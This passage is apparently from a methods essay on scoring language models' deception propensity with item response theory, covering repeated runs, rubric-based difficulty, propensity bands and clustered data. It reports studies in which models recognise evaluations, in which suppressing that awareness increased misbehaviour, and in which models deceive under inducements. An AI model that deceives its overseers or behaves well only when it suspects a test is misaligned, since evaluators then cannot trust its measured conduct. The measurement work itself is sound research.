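Repeated samples from one model can give different answers to the same prompt. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) asked models ten times, under one prompt, whether they were in an evaluation or a real deployment. GPT 5.2 answered that it was in an evaluation seven times and that it was unsure three times, while Claude Sonnet 4 always concluded that it was in an evaluation. But in some transcripts the model treated the question itself as a sign of a test. GPT 5.2 also refused the illegal instructions either way, so the difference in its stated beliefs had no visible effect.

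Other experiments do find that reasoning about being evaluated affects behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites counterfactual tests in which such reasoning made models less likely to act covertly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which suppressing this reasoning inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave when given an opportunity.

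The effect on calibration depends on how evenly the suspicion divides the runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites evidence that the prompt largely determines, before any reasoning begins, how likely a model is to voice suspicion. A 50% likelihood would split the runs evenly, while a 1% likelihood would leave almost all of them in the same state. In the environments of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, models very rarely voiced suspicion, though they may have been suspicious more often than they wrote.

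The algebra data show little sign of states that last through a run. Liu and colleagues put all 20 questions in one prompt, so a run could in principle have done better or worse across all of them. The trait estimates for a single model's runs had a standard deviation of 0.29 to 0.58, compared with 0.98 for people. But 20 items of this kind give each estimate a standard error of at least 0.45, or somewhat less if the software pulls estimates towards the average. Runs with the same underlying trait level would therefore have produced about as much spread. Algebra also offers few occasions to adopt a plan and stick to it, so we can infer little about deception from this result.

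A direct test would compare the same scenarios in shared and separate contexts. Psychometricians usually look for leftover dependence with Yen's Q3, the correlation between two items after subtracting what the fitted curves predict. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) computed Q3 for five benchmarks, with different models as the rows. The averages were between 0.002 and 0.011, and at most 2.1% of item pairs exceeded 0.2 after an adjustment. For one model under one prompt, plain correlations are enough, because there are no differences in trait value to subtract. With 400 runs, their standard error is 0.05, small enough to detect the 0.21 in the example. If the correlation appears only when the scenarios share a context, the runs differ in a lasting state.

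### Counts and probabilities in one row

When each scenario has its own session, the researcher can keep all the runs and still give the model a single row. The cell for scenario 3 then holds a count, such as 12 deceptive reports in 40 runs. With K deceptive reports in R runs, the cell contributes

K log P + (R − K) log(1 − P)

to the log-likelihood that the program maximises, where P comes from the usual curve. Forty separate rows would contribute exactly the same amount if the program forced them to share one trait value. Collapsing them loses only the arbitrary pairing of runs across scenarios, and it prevents the program from counting 40 runs as 40 respondents, an error known as pseudoreplication.

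Takayama and Shimizu extend this to answer probabilities. On a multiple-choice benchmark, some systems report the probability the model gave each option. If the correct option received 0.7, the cell can hold 0.7 instead of 1 or 0, and it counts in the formula as 0.7 of a correct answer. Counts and probabilities enter the formula in the same form, so one table can include models with either kind of data or both. The method assumes that both kinds have the same expected value for a given model and item.

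Under that assumption, a probability is never noisier than a binary answer. For any number Q between 0 and 1, Q² is at most Q, so the variance of Q around its mean P is at most P(1 − P), the variance of a 0-or-1 answer. The size of the gap depends on how much the probability varies across repeated readings. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, at a mean of 0.3, the standard deviation was 0.46 for a binary answer and 0.10 for a probability. They based the variation in the probability loosely on published measurements of language models.

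Takayama and Shimizu compared four arrangements, in which simulated respondents all gave binary answers, all gave probabilities, were split evenly between the two formats, or all used both. Each respondent answered each item five times in each format it used. The square-root relation between item error and the number of respondents held in all four arrangements, but for the same number of respondents, probabilities alone gave the smallest errors and binary answers alone the largest. More repeats would similarly make each respondent more informative, but it would still count as one respondent.

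Takayama and Shimizu then started with 100 respondents with binary answers on a 100-item test and added more respondents. Adding 50 with probabilities reduced the item errors slightly more than adding 100 with binary answers. When they instead started with 100 respondents with probabilities and added some with binary answers, the item errors at first went up. The method gives every observation equal weight, so noisy answers dilute precise ones. They suggest weighting the two formats differently in future work.

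These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the simulated respondents, like those of Truong and colleagues, differ from the item curves only through random noise. A real model's true rate can also differ from the curve, and repeated runs don't reduce that difference. Suppose models with the same trait value have true deception rates that vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15. One model's observed share will then typically differ from the curve by about 0.17 with 40 runs and by 0.15 with 400. After a few dozen runs, the money is better spent on testing another model.

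### Leaderboard data on 6,544 entries

Takayama and Shimizu also applied the method to real answers on the MMLU benchmark. They used probabilities for 6,465 model entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, binary answers for 57 from HELM (a benchmark collection run by Stanford), and both kinds of data for another 22, for a total of 6,544.

The results show how far related models depart from the curves together. In high school government and politics, a plot of each entry's estimated ability against the average probability it gave to the correct answers showed several curved bands instead of one, and models derived from Mistral made up most of one band. The bands nearly merged when the average gave more weight to items with higher discriminations. Takayama and Shimizu point out that the fitting procedure forces this agreement, so it is not evidence that the family differences disappeared. The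 6,544 entries are far from 6,544 independent respondents, even though each cell is measured precisely.

The assumption that the two formats have the same expected value does not hold well for the 22 entries with both kinds of data. HELM's binary answers generally gave higher ability estimates than the leaderboard's probabilities. Much of the difference comes from how the two sources define a response. HELM records the answer at a temperature of zero, when the model always picks its most probable option. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 60% on every question would have an average probability of 0.60 but a HELM accuracy of 100%. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into answers in this way, the leaderboard accuracies came much closer to HELM's. The remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects, perhaps because the prompts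 or the model versions differed.

For these 22 models, adding the binary answers also made the ability estimates less precise. With the item parameters fixed, the typical standard error was 0.13 from probabilities alone, 0.50 from binary answers alone and 0.18 from both.

A deception researcher faces the same danger when combining data from different sources. If a model has a 30% chance of deceiving and a single token determines whether it does, it will never deceive at a temperature of zero. A study at temperature zero would record 0, while a study that sampled the model 40 times at a higher temperature might record 12 out of 40. If the researcher put both results in one table, the effect of temperature would look like a difference between models.

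### Why long episodes need counts

Most deception scenarios have no answer probability to record. The model may read files, use tools and write several paragraphs before anyone can judge whether its report is deceptive, and countless different reports would qualify. No interface provides their combined probability. Takayama and Shimizu note a similar obstacle for reasoning models even on multiple-choice questions, because the reasoning comes between the prompt and the answer.

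One partial solution is to end each episode with a yes-or-no question and record the probability of a false answer, as Shkolnikov did for the insider-trading scenario. Averaging this probability over 40 episodes should give a less noisy estimate than counting 40 sampled answers. But when Shkolnikov let the models reason first, they stated their answer before the question in about 87% of cases. The probability then mostly reflects what the model has just written and adds little information to a 1 or a 0. This method also requires token probabilities, which many providers of frontier models do not give. For those models, the cell has to hold a count of complete runs.

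## Setting item difficulty without a population of AI respondents

Researchers fill a response table with checkpoints, personas or repeated runs so that they can estimate each item's difficulty from the data. A researcher who gets the difficulties from another source needs only one row to score a model. They can run that model alone, see how its deception rate changes from mild scenarios to harsh ones, and estimate its trait value.

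Taking item difficulties from an outside source also solves the main problem with using one model's runs, which is that a single rate cannot separate an item's discrimination from its difficulty. Suppose the five deception scenarios have known difficulties of 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, and a model deceives in 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% of its runs, respectively. The log-odds of deception rise by about one for each one-point drop in difficulty, so the slope is about 1. The model deceives half the time at a difficulty of 0, so its θ is 0. This calculation uses no other model's answers, but someone has to supply the difficulties.

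### Difficulty from a rubric

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) takes item difficulties from written rubrics. Its system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and how unusual the task is. Each demand has its own rubric, with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above and three example questions per level. A 19th rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

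The levels refer to people rather than AI models. Zhou and colleagues had in mind stages of education, from elementary to graduate school, for the knowledge demands. They judged from education statistics that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, and they extended this rule of thumb to all the demands. About one person in 100 should be able to answer a level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a level 5 question.

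GPT-4o read each question with one rubric at a time, reasoned in writing and gave a whole-number level. It produced almost 290,000 ratings for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions for each demand, with three raters per question, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. On an agreement index where 0.7 counts as good, GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the settled ratings. The researchers averaged 0.83 among themselves before the discussion.

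To measure a model on one demand, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level. This left 3,785 questions for measuring Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural sciences. They plotted the share of correct answers at each level and fitted a falling logistic curve. The curve crossed one half at level 4.3, and they call this value the model's ability. If someone repeated the 699 questions at level 5 another 500 times, the model's average accuracy would drop from 62% to below 40%, but the curve and the ability would not change.

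Llama answered each question once, at a temperature of zero. A probability of one half at level 4.3 on this curve means that Llama would get about half of the questions at that level right, and it may get the same half right every time. This differs from both of Holland's readings, in which the probability is over repeated runs of one respondent or over a random draw of respondents.

The curve is less reliable for strong models, which still answer many level 5 questions correctly. To make the curve eventually fall, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and give it half the total weight in the fit. An ability estimate well above 5 therefore depends a good deal on that point.

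In an essay written after *Nature* published the work in 2026, the ADeLe Team explains why it avoids populations of models. If every model of a generation has some capability, a statistical analysis of the differences between those models will miss it. The team also notes that studies of different sets of models have found one, two or three underlying capabilities. The same argument applies to deception. If every frontier model is honest in scenarios 1 to 3, a calibration on those models has to discard all three. Setting difficulty with a rubric keeps them, so a developer can still report that a model stayed honest at those levels.

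### A band instead of a threshold

More ability never makes a question harder, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. An investor can lose money by being reckless or by being too timid to take a good bet. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each item a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and expect a model to succeed if its θ lies between them. The probability of success is the product of two logistic curves:

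P = A × 1 / (1 + exp(−s(θ − L))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−s(U − θ)))

The first curve rises as θ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as θ passes the upper one. Without an adjustment, their product never reaches 1. In the middle of a band from −2 to 2, with a slope of 1, each curve is at 0.88 and the product is 0.78. For a band from −0.5 to 0.5, the product would be 0.39, which would imply that even a perfectly suited model usually fails. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correct this by making the slope steeper for narrow bands, s = a + exp(1/r) − 1, where r is half the band's width. They then choose A so that the peak is exactly 1. At either limit, the probability stays near one half (between 0.50 and 0.57 when a = 1).

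One of their items measures a preference for red (positive) over blue (negative). The model chooses between a red car that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9 and a yellow one that gets 21.2. An unbiased model picks the yellow car. The annotator, GPT-4.1, set the limits at −2 and 2, so r is 2. With a = 1, s is 1.65 and A is 1.08. For a model with a mild preference for red, at θ = 1, the two curves are at 0.99 and 0.84, and P is 0.90. P falls to 0.54 at θ = 2 and 0.17 at θ = 3. It has the same values for a preference for blue, at θ = −1, −2 and −3.

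A single number could not replace the two limits. The midpoint between them is 0 both for an item that only a perfectly neutral model gets right and for an item on which colour makes no difference.

The limits GPT-4.1 gives do not quite match those in the formula. GPT-4.1 reports the last level at which a model would still choose correctly, so the point where the probability is one half can lie up to one level further out. There is another mismatch at the ends of the scale. One item offers a researcher a guaranteed $500 or a 75.2% chance of $515, and its band for risk aversion runs from −1 to +3. Even the most risk-averse model would take the guaranteed money, but if an analyst enters 3 as the upper limit, the formula gives a model at θ = 3 only a 54% chance of doing so. An analyst should treat an endpoint of 3 as no limit.

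A researcher who scores deception directly doesn't need a band, because a stronger tendency to deceive always makes deception more likely. The ordinary curve is the two-sided curve with one limit moved to infinity. A band would be useful if the researcher scored good conduct instead. For example, suppose a report to a client should admit a mistake but keep another client's data private. A deceptive model would fail by hiding the mistake, and an overly candid model would fail by revealing the data.

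### Prompting models towards either pole

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the two-sided curve on four propensities: colour preference, risk aversion, extraversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They kept their roughly 1,400 multiple-choice items easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a bias rather than a lack of ability.

They ran 12 models, ten from six open-weight families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1) plus GPT-4o and o1. Each model answered once without a system prompt and once under each of seven prompts, which ranged from an absolute bias towards one pole (−3) through neutrality (0) to an absolute bias towards the other (+3). The +2 prompt for risk aversion, for example, told the model to take the safe option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much or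 the safe one meant a significant loss. The researchers then estimated θ for each prompt with the limits fixed. Because the prompts state the bias outright, a model that shows it is only following instructions, as with personas, but that is an advantage when testing a scale.

The prompted level and the estimated θ correlated at 0.90 or more in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Extraversion had the fewest correlations this high, with only four of the 12 models reaching 0.90. Nemotron's estimated θ was 2.74 under the prompt for extreme introversion, close to the extraverted end of the scale.

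The scale was much better at placing heavily biased models than ordinary ones. For risk aversion without a system prompt, the pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 when the curve predicts no better than a constant success rate, was 0.12 or less for 11 of the 12 models. A likely reason is that GPT-4.1 found each item's limits by working outwards from 0, so every band includes 0. A nearly neutral model should therefore get almost everything right, and its few errors would have little to do with risk. The standard errors do not reflect this poor fit. GPT-4o's unprompted estimate was −1.34 with a standard error of 0.02, although its pseudo-R² was slightly negative.

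The researchers also tested whether the annotations help predict behaviour on other tasks. They took 360 questions about short passages. The passages did not answer half of these questions, so a model prone to ultracrepidarianism should invent answers to them. A classifier predicted which questions each model would get right, first from the 18 ADeLe demands alone and then with the propensity limits added. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.69 before the limits for ultracrepidarianism were added, and adding them raised it by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on the prompt.

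The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity. When they left a whole benchmark out of the training data, three sets of propensity limits improved AUROC by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. When the training data included other questions from the same benchmarks, the limits gave no significant gain. Using the midpoint of each band instead of both limits generally gave worse predictions.

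These gains are small, and they come from the item annotations, which the classifier learned to use from recorded successes and failures. A stricter test would estimate θ on the colour or risk items, put it into the two-sided curve and compare the predicted success rates with the model's behaviour on a different set of items. That would show whether one number summarises a model's propensity.

### Twenty-eight propensities

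*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides rubrics and items for 28 propensities, including conscientiousness, need for power and Machiavellianism, but not deception. GPT-4o used the rubrics to write the 8,376 items, each meant to separate two neighbouring levels, and labelled each with its intended band. GPT-5.1 then read each item and its rubric without seeing the label and assigned its own band. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and differed by at most one level at each end for 83.2%.

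The second figure is weaker evidence than the exact matches that GPT-5.1 was reading the items. The labels take only six forms, in equal numbers: −3 to 0, −3 to 1, −3 to 2, −2 to 3, −1 to 3 and 0 to 3. An annotator that ignored the items and always answered "−2 to 2" would be within one level at both ends for four of the six forms, or 67% of the items. No constant answer could exactly match more than 17%.

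Exact agreement also depended heavily on the label. It was 60% for bands from −2 to 3 but less than 9% for the two kinds of band with a limit at 0, which GPT-5.1 tended to extend past 0. Items with a limit at 0 are the ones that should detect a slight bias. Among the propensities with the most items, exact agreement ranged from 62% for cooperativeness to 6% for psychopathy.

An error of one level matters for prediction. With a slope of 1, a model exactly at an item's only limit should succeed half the time. If the true limit is one level further out, the model will succeed 73% of the time.

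GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 worked from the same rubrics, so even perfect agreement between them would not show that the bands describe when any AI system changes its choice. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the bands. They did not estimate any model's propensity or test whether the rubrics predict behaviour, which they leave to later experiments.

### Adding up a scenario's features

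A researcher who writes the items can build the difficulty in. The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer described in 1973 and Zhou and colleagues name as an inspiration for ADeLe, replaces each item's separate difficulty with a sum of effects from its features. For the deception scenarios, the features might be the stakes for the model, from 0 to 2, and whether honesty conflicts with a goal that the model has received (1 if so, 0 if not). Suppose that

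b = 3 − stakes − 2 × conflict

| Scenario | Stakes | Goal conflict | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| New | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The starting value and two effects reproduce all five difficulties and predict a sixth, for a scenario no model has seen. This prediction is the method's great attraction, because an ordinary calibration gives no information about new items. A model with a slope of 1 and θ = 0 deceives in 27% of its runs of scenario 3 and should deceive at the same rate in the new scenario. In 400 runs, that is about 108 deceptive reports, with a standard deviation of 9. If the researcher counted 200, either the two features have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, or the scenario has some other feature that matters, such as a cue that it is a test.

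The researcher still has to estimate the two effects from some respondent's answers. One model is enough in principle, because switching on a feature raises that model's log-odds of deceiving by the size of the feature's effect. But the estimates describe only that model. In the study by Xu and colleagues, inducements raised the log-odds of deception by about 1.3 for Claude Opus 5 and by more than 7 for Grok 4.5, so no single value would fit both.

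Estimating the features' effects from many models' responses again requires a population of AI respondents. The population could perhaps be smaller, because a researcher with 50 scenarios would estimate three numbers instead of 50 difficulties. This reduction assumes that the listed features account for all of the difficulty, so that two scenarios with the same stakes and the same conflict are equally tempting however they are written.

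### Human time as difficulty

Difficulty can also come from human test-takers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes this as an inversion of item response theory, because the difficulty is known in advance and used to predict the AI system's success. A system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks on which it succeeds half the time. It serves as θ but is expressed in minutes or hours, so a reader can understand it without knowing about the other systems in the study. ADeLe has a similar scale, called volume, on which an annotator judges how long a task would take a competent person.

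Human completion times are expensive to collect for the long tasks that matter most for strong systems. The version of the test that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that every tenfold increase in time is an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than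 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian needed results from a population of AI respondents to find the flat stretch, because human times alone could not have revealed it.

Fixed difficulties also don't help once a system solves nearly every task. In a March note, METR (2026) reports that its results are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as fewer tasks remain unsolved. Correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

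Deception has no obvious counterpart to completion time as a measure of difficulty. A researcher could give the five scenarios to office workers, with the threat of dismissal instead of replacement by another model, and record how many hide the mistake. But a threat that tempts a person to lie may have no effect on an AI model. Even for simple questions about language, Lalor and colleagues found that the difficulties for people and for neural networks matched only loosely.

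### How independent the scale is

Zhou and colleagues describe each model's measured ability as completely independent of other models. This is true in that adding a sixteenth model to their study would not have changed the results of the other 15. But the study's design still depended on populations of people and models, because the difficulty levels refer to shares of people and the researchers accepted only benchmarks on which the best models of the time scored below 75%.

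The annotator, GPT-4o, was also one of the 15 AI models under test. Its difficulty ratings predicted its own successes better than they predicted any other model's. But two methods that ignored the ratings also predicted GPT-4o's successes best, so the result is probably not due to GPT-4o rating questions as hard when it would fail them itself.

A constant error by the annotator doesn't make predictions wrong. If it rates every deception scenario one level too low, every θ also comes out one level too low, and predictions for other scenarios with the same error are still correct. Predictions go wrong when the error differs between kinds of scenario. Suppose the annotator judges short scenarios well but doesn't notice that a model can easily overlook a threat spread over ten emails. It gives a long scenario a difficulty of 0 when the correct value is 1. With a slope of 1.5, a model with θ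 = 0 is then predicted to deceive in half of its runs but does so in only 18%.

Random errors in the annotator's ratings make the fitted curve too flat, so the model seems to respond less to pressure than it does. The difficulties of the five scenarios have a standard deviation of 1.4. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the fitted slope will be roughly two thirds of the true one.

### Checking the scale on new items

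Defenders of outside scales can reply that a scale can be tested by its predictions for new items, so it doesn't have to be shown to be right in advance. Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of test for ability. For each of the 15 models, they trained a classifier to predict success from a question's 19 ratings. On other questions from the same tasks, the classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.84, the same as a Llama model fine-tuned on the question text. On benchmarks absent from the training data, the classifiers still averaged 0.75, while the fine-tuned model fell to 0.69. The classifiers also had a lower average calibration error, 0.04 compared with 0.12.

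This is good evidence that the ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over to new material. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The result also doesn't show that the levels are in the right order, because this kind of classifier (a random forest) can use a rating even if level 4 questions are easier than level 3 ones. The success curves are better evidence of the order, since they generally fall as the level rises.

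A deception researcher could run a more direct check on a single model. The researcher rates ten scenarios in advance, runs the model 40 times in each of five of them, and estimates its slope and trait value. The curve then predicts the rate of deceptive reports in each of the other five. With a slope of 1 and θ = 0, a scenario rated 0.5 should produce about 15 deceptive reports in 40 runs, with a standard deviation of 3. A count of two would mean the rating is wrong or the scenario differs from the others in some way the rubric omits.

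The check works only if the model sometimes deceives. If a frontier model reports honestly in all 400 runs, the result is consistent with any ordering of the ten scenarios, and the difficulty ratings still rest only on the annotator's judgment. A researcher could confirm the ratings on a less honest model, but they may not hold for the honest one, as with calibration on older models.

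## How many independent respondents a nested data set contains

Checkpoints, personas and repeated runs add rows to the table without adding separately trained models. The rows are nested because runs belong to a persona, personas to a model, and models to a family of related models. How much information the extra rows add depends on how similar the rows within a group are, and on whether the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the tested models or about other models.

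### Pseudoreplication

Counting 40 runs as 40 respondents is pseudoreplication, like weighing three mice ten times each and claiming a sample of 30. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examines whether code quality predicts how many tokens a model spends on a review. Three models reviewed the same code changes. When the researchers pooled all the rows from their pilot, the effect looked statistically significant (p = 0.044). But a change that is hard for one model to review tends to be hard for the others, so the rows were not independent. The p-value rose to 0.19 when the researchers grouped the rows by code change, and to 0.25 when they grouped them by repository.

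Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes three units. The unit of observation is a single response, the experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently, and the unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. In the deception study, every scored report is an observation. The experimental unit is the model if the study compares models, the prompt condition if it compares prompts within one model, and the session if it only measures how repeatable one model's answers are. A run can therefore be a legitimate unit only for questions about the model that produced it.

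When the question concerns language models in general, the simplest remedy is to average each model's runs and analyse the averages. A multilevel model keeps every run and accounts for which language model produced it. Lin notes that the two approaches are equivalent when every language model has the same number of runs. Lin also notes that a multilevel model needs perhaps 20 or more language models for stable variance estimates, though no single cutoff suits every study. If there are fewer than five, Lin advises treating the results as essentially descriptive and not generalising beyond the tested models. Any wider claim should then rest on a good sample of items.

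*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8 to 12% of the time on panels of 11 to 20 models, even after the usual correction for clustering. A panel of twelve models falls within that range.

### What 480 runs are worth

Suppose a researcher runs 12 models 40 times each in one scenario, under one system prompt. The models' deception rates average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across models.

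A single 0-or-1 answer with a mean of 0.30 has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Differences between models account for 0.20² = 0.04 of this, so two runs of the same model have a correlation of 0.04/0.21 = 0.19. Survey statisticians use this correlation, ρ, to calculate the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. With n runs per model,

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ = 1 + 39 × 0.19 ≈ 8.4

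The effective number of respondents is 480/8.4, or about 57. The standard error of the average rate is therefore √(0.21/57) = 0.061, whereas treating the 480 rows as independent would give 0.021.

| Models | Runs per model | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.132 |
| 12 | 10 | 44 | 0.069 |
| 12 | 40 | 57 | 0.061 |
| 12 | Unlimited | 63 | 0.058 |
| 48 | 10 | 177 | 0.034 |

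The last line uses the same 480 runs as the third but spreads them over four times as many models, which nearly halves the standard error.

The number of independent respondents depends heavily on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same model. If every model had the same 0.30 chance of deceiving on each run, ρ would be 0 and the 480 runs would count as 480 independent respondents. If each model behaved the same way on every run, ρ would be 1 and the runs would count as only 12, one per model.

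The formula predicts real data well. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems in which many variants share a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points when the problems came from 10 templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100. The formula, applied to pilot data on other questions, predicted a ratio of 3.49 between the two standard deviations, and the measured ratio was 3.52. Both ratios are medians over 20 splits of the data.

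Repeated measurements within a group are worth at most 1/ρ independent measurements, however many there are. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark, which puts the limit between 1.05 and 1.7. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that a language model's ten ratings of the same item were worth between one and two independent ratings. The deception example has a higher limit, about 5 per model, because its models are less consistent.

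The correlation should exclude agreement that arises only because the models answer correctly. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) asked five models whether software packages involved cryptography and concluded that their combined answers were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. This figure is probably too low, because the formula would count five models that judged every package correctly as one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* avoids the problem by comparing only items with the same correct answer. Likewise, for calibration, the correlation should include only shared departures from the item response curve.

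Clustering also weakens the evidence from a study that finds no deception. If the average deception rate is 1% and the 480 runs are independent, the chance that all of them are honest is 0.8%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model for clustered data like these, in which each group has its own rate drawn from a beta distribution. Under that model, with ρ still at 0.19, the chance rises to about 29%. Putting the effective number of 57 into the ordinary formula would give 56%, so the design effect adjusts the chance in the right direction but is inaccurate for rare events.

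### Discrimination rests on the 12 models

The figure of 57 applies only to the average deception rate. Discrimination depends on comparisons between models, so the researcher has only 12 points to fit the curve to, however many runs there are.

Suppose the scenario has a discrimination of 1, the trait values have a standard deviation of 1, and each model's log-odds of deceiving depart from the curve by about 0.5. These values produce the spread of 0.20 in the example. Even if the researcher knew all 12 trait values exactly, the standard error of the discrimination would be about 0.20. Unlimited runs of these 12 models would lower it to 0.14. A program that treated the 480 rows as independent would report a standard error of about 0.13.

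The unit of the scale adds a further error. As *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, an estimate of the variance between systems has only as many degrees of freedom as there are systems, minus one, no matter how many rows the table has. With 12 models, the estimated standard deviation of the trait values has a standard error of about 1/√22, or 21%. Discriminations are expressed in units of that standard deviation, so all of them inherit the error. (Even with 192 models, the most discriminating items lost much of their discrimination in a second half of the cohort.)

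### Whether 12 models are a sample

This assumes that the 12 models are a sample from a larger population. A researcher who has tested every frontier model might argue that there are no others to sample, so the only uncertainty is in the runs. Variance within models accounts for 0.17 of the total 0.21, so the standard error of the average rate would then be √(0.17/480), or 0.019.

Statistical theory supports this objection. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the units or assigned the treatments, and that correlation within groups is not enough to require it. For example, a survey of all 12 members of a committee has no sampling error from the choice of members, however much they disagree.

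Researchers sometimes treat the models as fixed and sometimes as a sample from a larger population. A worked example for the evaluation software from tidyverse, a collection of R packages, compares three language models on 75 questions and treats the models as the effects of interest. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also treats the model as a fixed choice, but treats items, prompt wordings and repetitions as random. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), however, includes a measure of reliability that treats seven providers' models as a sample from a broader population of possible models.

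The same distinction applies to questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in its summary of this work, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The usual standard error is too large for the first measure because it counts differences between the questions as noise. Similarly, the standard error of 0.021 from treating the deception rows as independent is slightly too large for the 12 models.

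Some cases lie in between. If 20 frontier models exist and the researcher tests 12 at random, only eight remain untested, so the between-model part of the variance is multiplied by 8/20. Qiu found that omitting this kind of correction caused errors of 13 to 21% on GSM-Symbolic and 25 to 35% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark.

| Models the claim covers | Standard error of the average rate |
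|---|---|
| The 12 tested models | 0.019 |
| A frontier of 20 models, 12 of them tested | 0.041 |
| A large population like these 12 | 0.061 |

Which line applies depends on the claim. "Model B deceived more often than Model A in scenario 3" concerns two tested models, so only the variation between runs matters. The same is true of "today's frontier models deceive in 30% of runs on average" if the researcher tested all of them. A claim that a certain training method reduces deception concerns models that developers have not yet trained with it, so the tested models are a sample.

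Almost any use of calibrated items involves models beyond those used to calibrate them. A developer calibrates scenario 3 to score a model that was not in the table, and the scenario's difficulty and discrimination are useful only if they hold for that model. Someone who wants to describe just the 12 models could report their 12 rates and skip the item response model. The census argument is therefore correct for comparing current models but gives little support to a calibration based on them.

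Predicting the deception rate of a single new model is even harder. If a thirteenth model comes from the same population, the best prediction is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.21, almost all of it due to differences between models. The true uncertainty may be larger, because next year's models may differ systematically from this year's. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) explicitly limit their conclusions to models, scaffolds and tasks like those in their data.

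### A model with several levels

A multilevel item response model lets the analyst keep all the rows without counting each as an independent respondent. Consider the full deception study, with 12 models, 10 personas per model and 40 runs per persona, and suppose the models come from four families of three. The trait value behind each answer is a sum of four parts:

θ = F + M + S + R

The log-odds of deception in a scenario are then

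log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b) + G + H

where a and b are the scenario's discrimination and difficulty as before.

| Term | Meaning | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| F | How far a family's typical tendency to deceive is from the overall average | 4 |
| M | How far a model is from its family's average | 12 |
| S | How much a persona shifts that model | 120 |
| R | A lasting state of one run, such as suspicion of a test | 4,800 |
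| G | A family's departure from the curve in one scenario | 20 |
| H | A model's departure from the curve in one scenario | 60 |

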